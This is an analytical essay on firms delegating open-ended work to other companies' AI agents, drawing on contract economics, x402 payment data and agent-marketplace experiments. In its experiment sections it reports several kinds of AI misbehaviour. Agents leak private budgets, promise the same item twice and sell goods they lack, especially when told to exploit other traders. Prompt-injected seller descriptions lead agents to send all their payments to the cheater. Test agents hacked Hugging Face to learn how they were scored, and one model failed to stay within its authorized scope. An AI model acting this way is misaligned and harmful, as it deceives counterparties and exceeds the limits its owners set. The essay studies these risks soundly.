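In this theory, closed and open delegation are the two ends of a scale, and a sender can specify any amount of detail in between. Suppose a shopkeeper orders leaflets from a printing company. "Print this file on 500 sheets of A5 paper" is nearly closed. "Make 500 leaflets for my sale" leaves the design to the company. "Bring more people into my shop" also leaves the company to decide whether to print anything.

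Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the printer's discretion can also concern timing. The instruction "Print another 500 when fewer than 50 are left" is closed because the printer only has to count, while "Print more if we need them" is open because the printer has to decide what "need" means.

Senders leave tasks open because they are busy or lack the skill, but often also because the right action depends on facts that only the receiver will find out, such as which paper is in stock that day. But the better a receiver is at solving problems for itself, the more often it does something the sender didn't expect. A helpful printer may fold a shopkeeper's leaflets without being asked, when the shopkeeper has bought a rack that only holds flat ones.

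Who checks the result is a separate matter, and Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities. The sender can check, as the machine maker does when it compares a ticket with the flight it requested. The receiver can check its own work, as the travel company's agent does when it marks a task "completed". The sender can ask a third party to check, or nobody checks. The receiver gains autonomy when the sender specifies less or gives up checks, and a company need not be equally cautious about both.

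The theory also contains a concession that helps novelty skeptics. Delegating to an autonomous agent "always requires some level of 'openness'", because the agent has to monitor and adapt its actions while it carries them out. Even the $40 card charge leaves the payment company's program to choose which server handles the request and how to reach the bank.

The card charge is also a request for a result. Its postcondition, in Meyer's sense, is that the card has paid $40 exactly once, and the shop never asks how the payment company does this. The delegation counts as closed because the postcondition covers everything about the charge that the shopkeeper cares about. The machine maker, by contrast, cares about the engineer's hotel and her sleep but mentions neither in the Osaka request. Discretion matters when it covers choices the sender cares about but hasn't written down.

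Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out the possibility that the receiver has its own goals. The conflicts they study come from a receiver that is too eager to help. This simplification is reasonable when the shopkeeper runs the receiving program herself, but poor when her supplier runs it.

### Who decides what the request left out

Economists have studied the same difference through contracts. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared a sales contract with an employment contract. In a sale, the two sides agree on a specific act and a price. An employee instead agrees to do whichever act the employer later picks from a range. A bakery that hires an assistant in January doesn't have to decide then whether he will work at the oven or the till on a given day in March.

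Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe this as a trade-off in which the employer gains flexibility but may use it at the worker's expense, so the range needs limits. Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, interprets Simon's employment contract as an ordinary purchase plus an option to choose the tasks later, and argues that this isn't what lawyers mean by employment.

The card charge is a sale in Simon's sense. An open request to another company's agent is neither a sale nor employment, because the seller's machine chooses the act. In a sale the buyer chooses it at the start, and in employment the buyer chooses it later. Simon's limits protect the worker from the buyer, but a company that sends an open request needs limits that protect it from whoever does the work.

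In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman also started from authority, but saw that two separate firms can agree on a schedule of prices and let the buyer choose the quantity. The web shop has roughly this arrangement with its cloud company, since its program decides how many servers to rent. The right to choose later therefore doesn't distinguish employees from outside suppliers. Hart and Grossman decided to ask instead who controls the things that a contract doesn't mention.

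When a contract doesn't cover a decision about how an asset is used, the asset's owner makes it, according to Grossman and Hart (1986) in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a certain number of books from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. The rights that a contract lists are specific rights, and the owner keeps all the others, which Grossman and Hart call residual rights.

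Hart shows how a supplier can use residual rights against its customer. A power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Nobody can list every impurity in advance, and ten years later ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The power plant could prevent this by buying the mine. But a mine manager who becomes the plant's employee has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain.

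A company that wants deliveries arranged faces a similar choice. If it runs its own agent, even on a hosted model, it can fill any gap in the agent's instructions by rewriting them. If a delivery company runs the agent, that company fills the gap, perhaps by telling the agent to prefer the company's own vans unless the customer objects. The software and the customer's message could be identical in both cases. The customer can avoid this by running the agent itself, but it may then lose the benefit of the delivery company's expertise.

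API suppliers have residual rights too. AWS alone decided how its Enactors would publish their lists, and its customers suffered when that design failed. An ordinary API call therefore already involves a second owner. An open request differs in that the contract leaves out more of what the buyer cares about.

Grossman and Hart also assume that once a gap appears, both sides can see it and renegotiate at no cost, which looks optimistic for AI agents. The power plant will notice the ash, but an agent may fill a gap and finish the job in forty seconds without the buyer ever learning about it. *Complexity and Contract* considers cases where someone must respond to an unexpected event before there is time to renegotiate, such as firefighters in a burning building. Hart points out that competition discourages suppliers from cutting quality. That should help with agents too, if customers can tell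 good work from bad.

### How far can the other side lean?

Residual rights would be harmless if the other company wanted exactly what its customer wants. A simple model shows how much disagreement a customer can tolerate.

Suppose the web shop orders shoes once a month. The right order is equally likely to be any number of pairs from 0 to 1,000. Let θ be the right number and a the number the shop receives, both in thousands. The shop's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

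The shopkeeper doesn't know θ. The best fixed instruction is to send 500 pairs every month, and its average loss is

∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The supplier's agent sees orders from hundreds of shops, so suppose it knows θ exactly. But the supplier earns money on every pair, and its agent sends θ + b. The number b is the agent's bias, and the shop's loss is always b². Delegation therefore beats the fixed instruction if

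b² < 1/12, or b < 1/√12 ≈ 0.29

The shopkeeper gains by letting the agent decide, as long as it sends fewer than 289 extra pairs. Even an agent that sends 200 extra pairs every month has a loss of 0.04, about half that of the fixed order.

The tolerance shrinks as the shopkeeper's own knowledge improves. If she knows that the right number is between 400 and 600, the tolerance falls to 58 pairs. It also shrinks if the agent makes mistakes. If its guesses about demand are typically off by 200 pairs in either direction, the loss rises by 0.04, and the agent can send at most 208 pairs too many on average before the fixed order becomes the better choice.

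The shopkeeper could ask the agent for advice and place the order herself. But she knows the agent exaggerates, so she discounts its advice, which gives it a reason to exaggerate more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed adviser with different interests reveals only a rough range. With a bias of 100 pairs, the supplier's agent can credibly say only whether the right number is above or below 300. The shopkeeper would then order 650 or 150 pairs, respectively, for an average loss of 0.031. If she let the agent decide, the loss would be 0.01.

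Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Informational control and organizational design* describes an exception in which the delegator can restrict how much the expert learns. Taking advice can then be better than delegating to a perfectly informed expert. The shopkeeper can't do this, because the supplier gets its information from other shops.

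A limit works better than advice in this example. An agent that would send 300 pairs too many has a loss of 0.09, slightly worse than that of the fixed order. If the shopkeeper limits it to 700 pairs, the average loss falls to 0.054. With the best limit for each bias, delegation beats the fixed order for any bias below 500 pairs. But she has to know whether the agent tends to send too many pairs or too few. An upper limit is useless if the supplier is saving scarce shoes for bigger customers and its agent sends too few.

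Some retailers let suppliers restock their shelves, a practice that Walmart and Procter & Gamble made well known in the 1980s. The supplier sees the store's sales and decides how much to send, usually to keep stock between agreed levels. In some arrangements the supplier also owns the goods until a shopper buys them, so it loses money if it sends too many. This reduces its bias toward oversupplying without the retailer having to measure that bias.

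Without such an arrangement, bias in another owner's agent is hard to observe. If 600 pairs arrive and the shop sells 500, the agent may have served the supplier's interests or merely misjudged the weather. Suppose the shopkeeper can estimate afterwards what the right order would have been, with a typical error of 300 pairs. It would take 36 monthly orders to detect a steady bias of 100 pairs at two standard errors. In those three years the supplier will probably have replaced the model or changed its instructions several times.

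She can't easily look inside the agent either. Tomašev and colleagues note that even if the supplier shared the agent's written reasoning, it wouldn't always match what led the model to its decision. They think flawed training goals can make an agent pursue the wrong thing, but that most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and companies, whose objectives the other side doesn't know.

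The customer can get one clue about the other owner's bias from how that owner earns its money. A lawyer who bills by the hour has a reason to prolong a dispute, and a travel company that earns commissions has a reason to favor expensive hotels. This suggests the direction of the bias, which is enough to decide what to limit, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Some commissions are also secret.

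### What an unreviewed open task costs

The cost formula for unreviewed calls, n · p · [(1 − d) · L + d · r], gives very different results for open tasks. For example, an importer with 10,000 shipments a year might ask a customs company's agent to get each one through customs "as cheaply as the rules allow". The agent has to choose a tariff code for the goods and decide whether they qualify for a lower rate.

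Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the shipments go wrong. The importer discovers half of these errors in time and corrects them for $50 each. The rest cost $2,000 each in overpaid duty or penalties. The total is

10,000 · 0.05 · (0.5 · $2,000 + 0.5 · $50) = $512,500

If a person earning $30 an hour spent ten minutes on each shipment and caught every error, the review would cost $50,000 and correcting the 500 errors would cost another $25,000. Reviewing every shipment would therefore cost about a seventh as much as reviewing none, whereas reviewing every card charge cost about a hundred times as much as reviewing none.

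These figures understate the cost of review, because someone who can spot every wrong tariff code in ten minutes probably earns more than $30 an hour. If each shipment took a $60-an-hour specialist a full hour, the review would cost $600,000, more than the errors. The importer would then have to accept the errors or stop using the agent for this work.

The result also depends on the agent's error rate, which better models may reduce. With ten-minute reviews, checking everything is no longer worthwhile once the agent makes fewer than about one error in 200 shipments. Companies may then sensibly leave the work unreviewed, as opponents of the adoption skeptics predict. But the importer has to know the error rate to make that decision. It discovers only 250 errors, half the total, so it can easily conclude that the agent makes half as many errors as it does.

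Tomašev and colleagues list properties of tasks that help predict these numbers. Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the outcome, largely determines d. Verifiability is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Reversibility affects L, since a company can discard a drafted email but can't take back one it has sent. L also rises with criticality, the severity of the consequences if the task goes badly. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing an attractive logo, even p is hard to define, because people disagree about what counts as an error.

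Card charges are easy to verify and can usually be refunded. Customs declarations can be much harder to verify and correct, because an overpayment looks like any other bill and the deadline for correcting it may pass. A company could face similar problems if it asked another owner's agent to negotiate with a supplier or answer a legal complaint.

The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is to split a task until somebody can verify each part. The importer could ask one service for the tariff code and another for the country of origin, and compare each answer with past rulings. Splitting the task moves the work back towards closed delegation, and somebody has to design the parts. It is also less useful when the overall plan matters more than any single step. For example, checking each step of a plan to close a warehouse may not reveal that the company chose the wrong warehouse.

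Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish delegation from the "rudimentary outsourcing" that a program hands to a subroutine, a small piece of code that does one fixed job. They normally reserve the word "delegation" for more complex tasks. In that sense, the card charge is barely delegation, and Salesforce's trillion API calls are mostly a precedent for something else. But a definition can't settle whether the difference matters. They themselves place full autonomy at "the other end of the spectrum" from such simple outsourcing, and novelty skeptics likewise see the difference as one of degree.

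### Firms have long bought open-ended work

A skeptic can argue from Falcone and Castelfranchi's scale that the difference is only one of degree. The shopkeeper can turn "bring more people into my shop" into an exact printing order by adding one detail at a time. No single detail makes the request closed, and every order along the way leaves the printer something to decide.

Companies also have long experience with open-ended requests. They ask a law firm to keep them out of court, or a consultant to find out why customers are leaving. These sellers and their clients have different owners and partly conflicting interests. The sellers often use methods the client can't follow, and they may subcontract some of the work. The client may not be able to judge the advice even years later.

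Businesses cope with these problems through references, second opinions and the threat to go elsewhere. They have always dealt with bias they couldn't measure. The bias model suggests this can be sensible, because a client who knows very little about the law can gain from even a fairly self-interested lawyer.

The skeptic can therefore find a precedent for each part of an open request to another company's agent. Firms already let machines deal with each other through APIs without reviewing each exchange, and they leave discretion to outsiders when they hire consultants.

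### Why the two precedents don't add up to a third

The fact that each precedent works separately doesn't show that the two would work together, because each works partly because of something the other lacks. Similarly, knowing that a sleeping pill and a glass of wine are each safe alone doesn't show that they are safe together.

| | A person looks at the particular case | No person looks at it |
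|---|---|---|
| **The receiver executes** | A clerk approves each purchase order | The $40 card charge |
| **The receiver has discretion** | A consultant recommends which warehouse to close | Another company's agent handles a customs shipment |

The card charge needs no reviewer because the receiving program makes no important decisions. The client can leave a great deal to the consultant because people are involved throughout. The consultant works on the question for weeks and calls if the instructions make no sense, and the client reads her report before closing anything. If a company delegates that much discretion without keeping people involved, neither reason for confidence applies.

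Clients may not review most of what they buy, and few people check their lawyer's research, but the lawyer has seen the case herself, so a person has still approved the work. She may be biased, but she can still notice that the contract names the wrong company, and she has a license and a reputation to lose. A second lawyer's opinion is useful partly because two lawyers are unlikely to make the same mistakes, whereas two agents built on the same model may well do so.

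The stronger objection is that the lower right cell of the table already has examples. Fraud scores and automatically accepted rent recommendations are another company's judgments, used without review. Automatic restocking also belongs in that cell if the supplier's program chooses the quantities.

Online advertisers delegate even more to another owner's machine. An advertiser using Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, supplies a budget, some text and pictures, and a goal, such as sales at an advertising cost of $20 each. Google's system then decides who sees which ad, where it appears and how much to bid. Google earns more when advertisers spend more, so its interests differ from theirs. Advertisers still give its system this discretion, and nobody reviews the individual decisions.

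Advertisers can accept this for reasons that also apply to fraud scores. The budget limits the direct loss, and the goal is a number. The system makes the same sort of decision repeatedly, so an advertiser can compare one month's sales with another's. But Google's own software often counts the sales that result from its ads, so the receiver is checking its own work. To get a measure that doesn't rely on Google's count, careful advertisers switch off their ads in a few cities and see whether sales there fall.

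These services close much of the gap between the two precedents, but only for narrow judgments that companies can count. Hosted language models broaden the precedent because they accept nearly any request, but the host has no stake in whether the shop refunds a customer. None of these examples combines an answer that nobody can list in advance, a case too unusual to have an error rate, and a receiver whose owner gains from a different answer. The customs shipments come close, but there are 10,000 of them, so the importer might still learn the error rate.

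### What "in kind" has to mean

People who argue about whether open requests are different in kind can easily misunderstand each other because the phrase has two meanings. If it means there is a sharp boundary, open requests don't qualify, because the shopkeeper's leaflet orders form a continuous scale. If it means any important difference, they do, but so does a $4 million card charge compared with a $40 one. Neither meaning helps a company decide whether it can let a request run without review.

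A more useful test is whether a safeguard that works for one request depends on a condition that the other doesn't meet. If it does, the requests differ in kind, and applying more of the same safeguard doesn't help. Larger card payments differ from smaller ones only in degree, because a company can respond by lowering its limits or testing more carefully. But measuring an error rate requires repeated decisions, so a company can't do it for a decision that it makes once.

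| Safeguard | What it depends on | Card charge | Automated advertising | One-off plan to close a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test before launch | The program handles the same input the same way | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing the answer with the request | The request states everything the sender cares about | Yes | Partly | No |
| Measuring an error rate | Many similar cases with known outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
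| A spending limit | Most of the possible harm is the money spent | Yes | Mostly | No |

By this standard, asking for a result isn't in itself different in kind from asking for an act. A company can ask another owner's agent for a program that passes 300 tests and leave the design to the agent. If the tests cover everything the company cares about, its computer can check the result without a person, as the shop's program checks a payment confirmation. But a program could pass all 300 tests and still expose customers' passwords if the tests leave out security.

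Either side can be proved wrong about a particular task under this test. Someone who doubts that the task is new has to name a safeguard whose condition it meets, and if they can, the other side has to concede. For the customs shipments, the importer could pay a specialist to check 500 at random. If she found 25 errors, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The importer could use that estimate to decide whether to review the rest, at least until the customs company changed its agent.

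## What happens when agents with different owners deal with each other?

The customs shipments are an invented example, but some real dealings between different owners' machines are on public record. Many use x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long been in the web's standards but was hardly used.

Suppose a company's sales agent needs a customer's phone number and asks a data seller for it. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a price of one cent. Without anyone approving the purchase, the agent signs a payment in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, and repeats the request. Another company, called a facilitator, pays the fee to record the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can count the payments afterwards. The seller's server then sends the number.

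### How many payments, and how many are real?

Tech Times reported that x402 had carried more than 165 million transactions worth roughly $50 million by late April 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Coinbase's Agentic.Market* (2026) reports that the figures accompanied the April 20 launch of a marketplace for agents by Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that built x402. Coinbase's counts don't fit together well. The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong Says Coinbase Processes $1T in Stablecoin Payments Annually* reports that the company counted 100 million payments up to the end of March and that its chief executive cited 160 million in June, fewer than the April figure. The counts may cover different blockchains.

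Others have since counted the payments directly on the blockchains, using lists of known facilitators. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers Base, the blockchain that carries most of the traffic, and gives a rougher count for Solana. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, covers three blockchains. Cryptopolitan (2026) gives a figure for one week in August.

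| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Times | Not stated | Up to late April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | The same | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
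| Cryptopolitan | Not stated | Week of August 17, 2026 | 8.7 million | $367,950 |

The press report's count was therefore about right, but the amounts are small by the standards of the API economy. Stripe receives 199 million API requests in about ten hours, and its customers take in $53 million in about fifteen minutes.

Most of the x402 payments are probably not trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced the money on Base and found that in 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could mean that someone was inflating the numbers or that a platform was moving its customers' money internally. Only 15% went to anyone outside such a group. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could be genuine trade, and Ling and colleagues could trace just $187,861 to a service they could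 name. Inflating the count is cheap because facilitators pay the fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, because a script that runs every night leaves the same record. Hodge first removed suspicious payments, which left $25.6 million, and then applied a loose and a strict test for behavior typical of agents. Of that money, 7.5% (about $1.9 million) passed the loose test and 0.6% (about $150,000) passed the strict one. Both tests select payers who pay varying prices, so they miss any agent that keeps buying the same thing.

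Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure, but it counts every payment with the same type of signature on five blockchains, and 88% of that money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains.

So far, x402 is weak evidence for the prediction that companies will soon let their agents trade on a large scale. Consumers have also been slow to buy through agents. OpenAI let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT, but only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had joined before OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026, according to Tech Times.

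### What do the agents buy?

None of these counts separates specified calls from open-ended work. The blockchain records the amount and the two wallets, but not the request.

The sellers' price lists give some idea of what agents buy. Levine writes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that they mostly buy tools for software developers. Firecrawl copies the contents of web pages for a cent per query, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images. Levine invests in this field but calls most of the published payment totals "noise". Hodge finds that most x402 sellers charge per call. Mastercard launched a competing service in June 2026. Its example, reported in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), is a merchant's agent that buys a domain name, web hosting, images and checkout pages.

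Nearly all of these are specified products. Images are a partial exception, because a request for "a cheerful banner for my shoe sale" leaves the design to the seller's model. Price doesn't show whether the buyer specified the product, either. Payments in the August week averaged about four cents, which can buy a database lookup or a language model's answer to an open question. Still, nothing in these records resembles the Osaka trip or the customs shipments.

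Field evidence on companies' agents hiring each other for open-ended work seems scarce, and researchers have mostly relied on simulations. In *Diagon* (2026), for example, each agent receives tasks that it is not allowed to do itself. It has to post them on a market, where other agents bid with a price and a written proposal.

The best-known experiments concern buying and selling. They test how agents agree on a price, choose among offers and rely on what the other side promises. An agent that hires another has to do all of these too, though the experiments don't test whether the hired agent does good work.

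### Would you notice that your agent was worse?

In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack. The agents posted items, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking their owners. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees met and exchanged the goods.

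All the agents in that market used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus.

Employees with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its owner roughly 12% or 13% on each deal. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

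The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku ones. With only 28 people, the true share who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so this is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Anthropic also showed the employees the results of all four runs. In a real market, someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have gotten $65.

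Telling agents to haggle hard didn't help much. Employees who did so sold no more items and paid no less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves.

A specified service couldn't have failed this way. The payment company charges the web shop the fee in their contract, however skilled the shop's programmer was. The loss in Project Deal arose because the owners let the agents negotiate the price. People who bargain poorly have the same problem, and they may not notice either.

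The experiment is limited because its participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and because Anthropic was testing its own models. Companies trying to profit from each other would probably bargain harder.

### Can an agent keep to a budget?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its owner's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models in both roles, with five budgets for each product.

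The stronger models again got better deals. When a weak model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, it paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from itself. Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1 for 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 charged itself. These are averages over 39 products, and since a house costs hundreds of times as much as a phone, the prices of a few houses largely determine them.

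Zhu and colleagues told every buyer's agent to reject any deal above its budget. The share of cases in which agents broke this rule ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Agents broke it only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were deliberately too low for any sensible deal, and in those cases the agents should have walked away. Another language model judged whether the two sides had reached a deal, and it may have misread some conversations.

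A card payment could also exceed a budget if a programmer forgot to set a limit. But a spending limit works just as well for an agent, because the card company's program blocks any charge above it, whatever the agent has agreed to.

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from wasting money within its budget. Some agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller's agent asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent revealed the budget despite instructions to keep it private, and the seller's agent then asked for about that much. If a phone retails for $900 and the budget is $1,000, the buyer's agent can pay $980 without exceeding the limit.

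Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets got discounts up to almost nine percentage points smaller, and concluded that these agents settled too early. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with only $700 for the $900 phone either gets a large discount or, if its agent follows the rules, doesn't buy it.

### Does the best offer win?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. For example, if a customer wanted a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers had invented all the customers and businesses, so they knew the best possible deal for each customer.

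The agents could do this job reasonably well. When Bansal and colleagues gave them the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but most of the commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dish and ignores the seating. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 44% with GPT-5, which was running with minimal reasoning.

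Every model strongly favored whichever offer arrived first. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. At the low end of that range, GPT-4.1 chose the third offer 13% of the time. This costs the customer nothing if all the offers are equally good. But once restaurants discover that a fast reply beats a lower price, they have little reason to cut their prices.

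A programmer could also write a program that accepts the first offer, but anyone who reads the code can see that rule and quickly change it. The owner of a language model has to discover the tendency by experiment, and can't be sure that new instructions will remove it.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. The businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews, made alarming claims about competitors, or included text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

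Older software had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the program's own command and the customer's text to the database separately. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the restaurant's description as text, and engineers don't yet have an equally reliable way to keep them apart. The fake awards are a different problem, since a fixed program that compares prices ignores them but a human customer might well believe them.

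### Promising the same phone twice

These experiments used models from 2025, so newer ones might behave differently. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but didn't repeat the tests of first offers or manipulation. It simulated a used-goods marketplace in which 100 agents traded items from real eBay listings for 30 days. Each of five models then took over the same 20 agents for another week, under three sets of instructions.

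With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these double promises.

Ordinary web shops make this mistake too, when two customers order the last pair of shoes at the same moment. Engineers have long prevented it by making the program reserve the pair for whoever orders first. Wang and colleagues deliberately left reservations out, because people who arrange sales by message have to keep track of their own promises.

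Wang and colleagues also found that, with ordinary instructions, 15% of the sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. Some of these cases may have been carelessness. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33% on average and to 55% for GPT-5.4. The agents' average earnings also rose, from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because they sold things they had never had.

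A dishonest owner can also publish false information through an ordinary API, but the owner has to write each lie or a rule that generates the lies. With an agent, the owner only has to give a general instruction to cheat, which buyers usually can't see, and the agent can then adapt its story to each buyer.

### Do agents stay within the task?

A company that lets another owner's agent choose how to do a job also relies on that agent to stick to the job. Two cases from 2026 give reason for caution. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't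 reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

In both cases OpenAI was testing its own systems, and Hugging Face hadn't given the agents a task. Because nobody had hired the agents, a customer can't use these cases to estimate how often a hired agent would exceed its instructions. But they do show that the company that builds an agent can't always keep it within its task, and a customer with less access to the agent is unlikely to do better.

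The payment company's program can't fail in quite this way. It can contain a bug, and a thief can misuse its access, as the Drift thefts showed, but it won't set itself a new goal while charging a card. Narrow access limits the damage in both cases.

### Would better markets solve this?

The objection that all of these markets were new and some were badly designed is partly right. A marketplace could reserve items, and it could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together, so that answering fast brings no advantage. Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a deadline, but they found that the stronger models chose about equally often among three identical businesses shown together in a list of search results, which suggests that it could work. They also suspect that their own design contributed to the harm from longer lists.

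Better models should also help, especially against manipulation, since Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick that fooled GPT-4o. But resisting manipulation didn't make it good at comparing offers. It was among the models with the strongest preference for the first offer, and in some tests it accepted that offer every time.

A better model also doesn't help everyone in the market. In Project Deal, a seller with a better agent gained at the buyer's expense. That particular inequality would disappear if everyone used the same model, but a large company can usually afford a better model than its customers. When a supplier's agent is biased, as in the shoe-order example, making it more capable may just make it better at serving the supplier.

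Reputation could punish sellers who cheat. The agents in BazaarBench could rate and report each other, but many still sold things they didn't have. The market ran for a week, which may have been too short for bad ratings to hurt those sellers, and Wang and colleagues didn't run the same market without ratings for comparison.

Reputation also requires sellers who stay in business. Of the roughly 80,000 sellers that received x402 payments on Base in July 2026, fewer than 6% received any in August, according to Bitquery. Among sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading in August, and a buyer could learn something from their records, but there were only 95 sellers in this group.

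Buyers could also have someone check the work before they pay. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that let agents trade without a central platform, describes the usual arrangement. The buyer's agent puts the money in escrow, where neither side can use it yet. The seller's agent delivers its work, an evaluator compares it with the agreed requirements, and the seller gets the money if the evaluator approves.

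This works well if the requirements are complete, as they are for a named seat on a flight. For the Osaka message, the evaluator has to use judgment. If the evaluator is another AI agent, according to *SoK*, a persuasive report can sway it, a seller can have reason to bribe it, and several such evaluators can make the same mistake. The escrow can then pay for a bad trip even though it works as designed.

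A person could check the work instead. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of important decisions, particularly when the stakes are high, but then the agents are no longer dealing with each other without human review.

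## Does the law treat software that judges differently from software that executes?

An owner whose agent makes a bad deal overnight is unlikely to get out of it by arguing that no person saw the deal, because courts accepted contracts made through machines long before there were language models. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. In 2007, another English court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically without the insurers' knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

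Legislators have written the same rule into statutes. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that acts for someone without human review, which includes the web shop's checkout. The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within preset instructions. But they commented that artificial intelligence might one day let programs learn from experience, and that courts could then interpret the definition to reflect that ability.

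Article 12 of a 2005 United Nations convention sets a similar rule for international contracts. According to UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, the convention was in force in 18 countries in 2024, and more than 30 had adopted its main provisions.

People who argue that delegation between machines is nothing new can fairly cite these rules, which apply however the software reached its answer. But the rules only stop someone from getting out of a contract just because no human reviewed it. A court can still set the contract aside for other reasons, such as a mistake, and then it may matter whether the software executed an instruction or made a judgment.

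### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which ensure that other traders always have someone to deal with. Its Quoter program placed these orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, also traded there through a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

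Boonen's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, it could not have calculated a price and would have stopped. He therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, another cryptocurrency, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. He thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at that price, but the fallback kept the program running and protected B2C2 if something strange happened.

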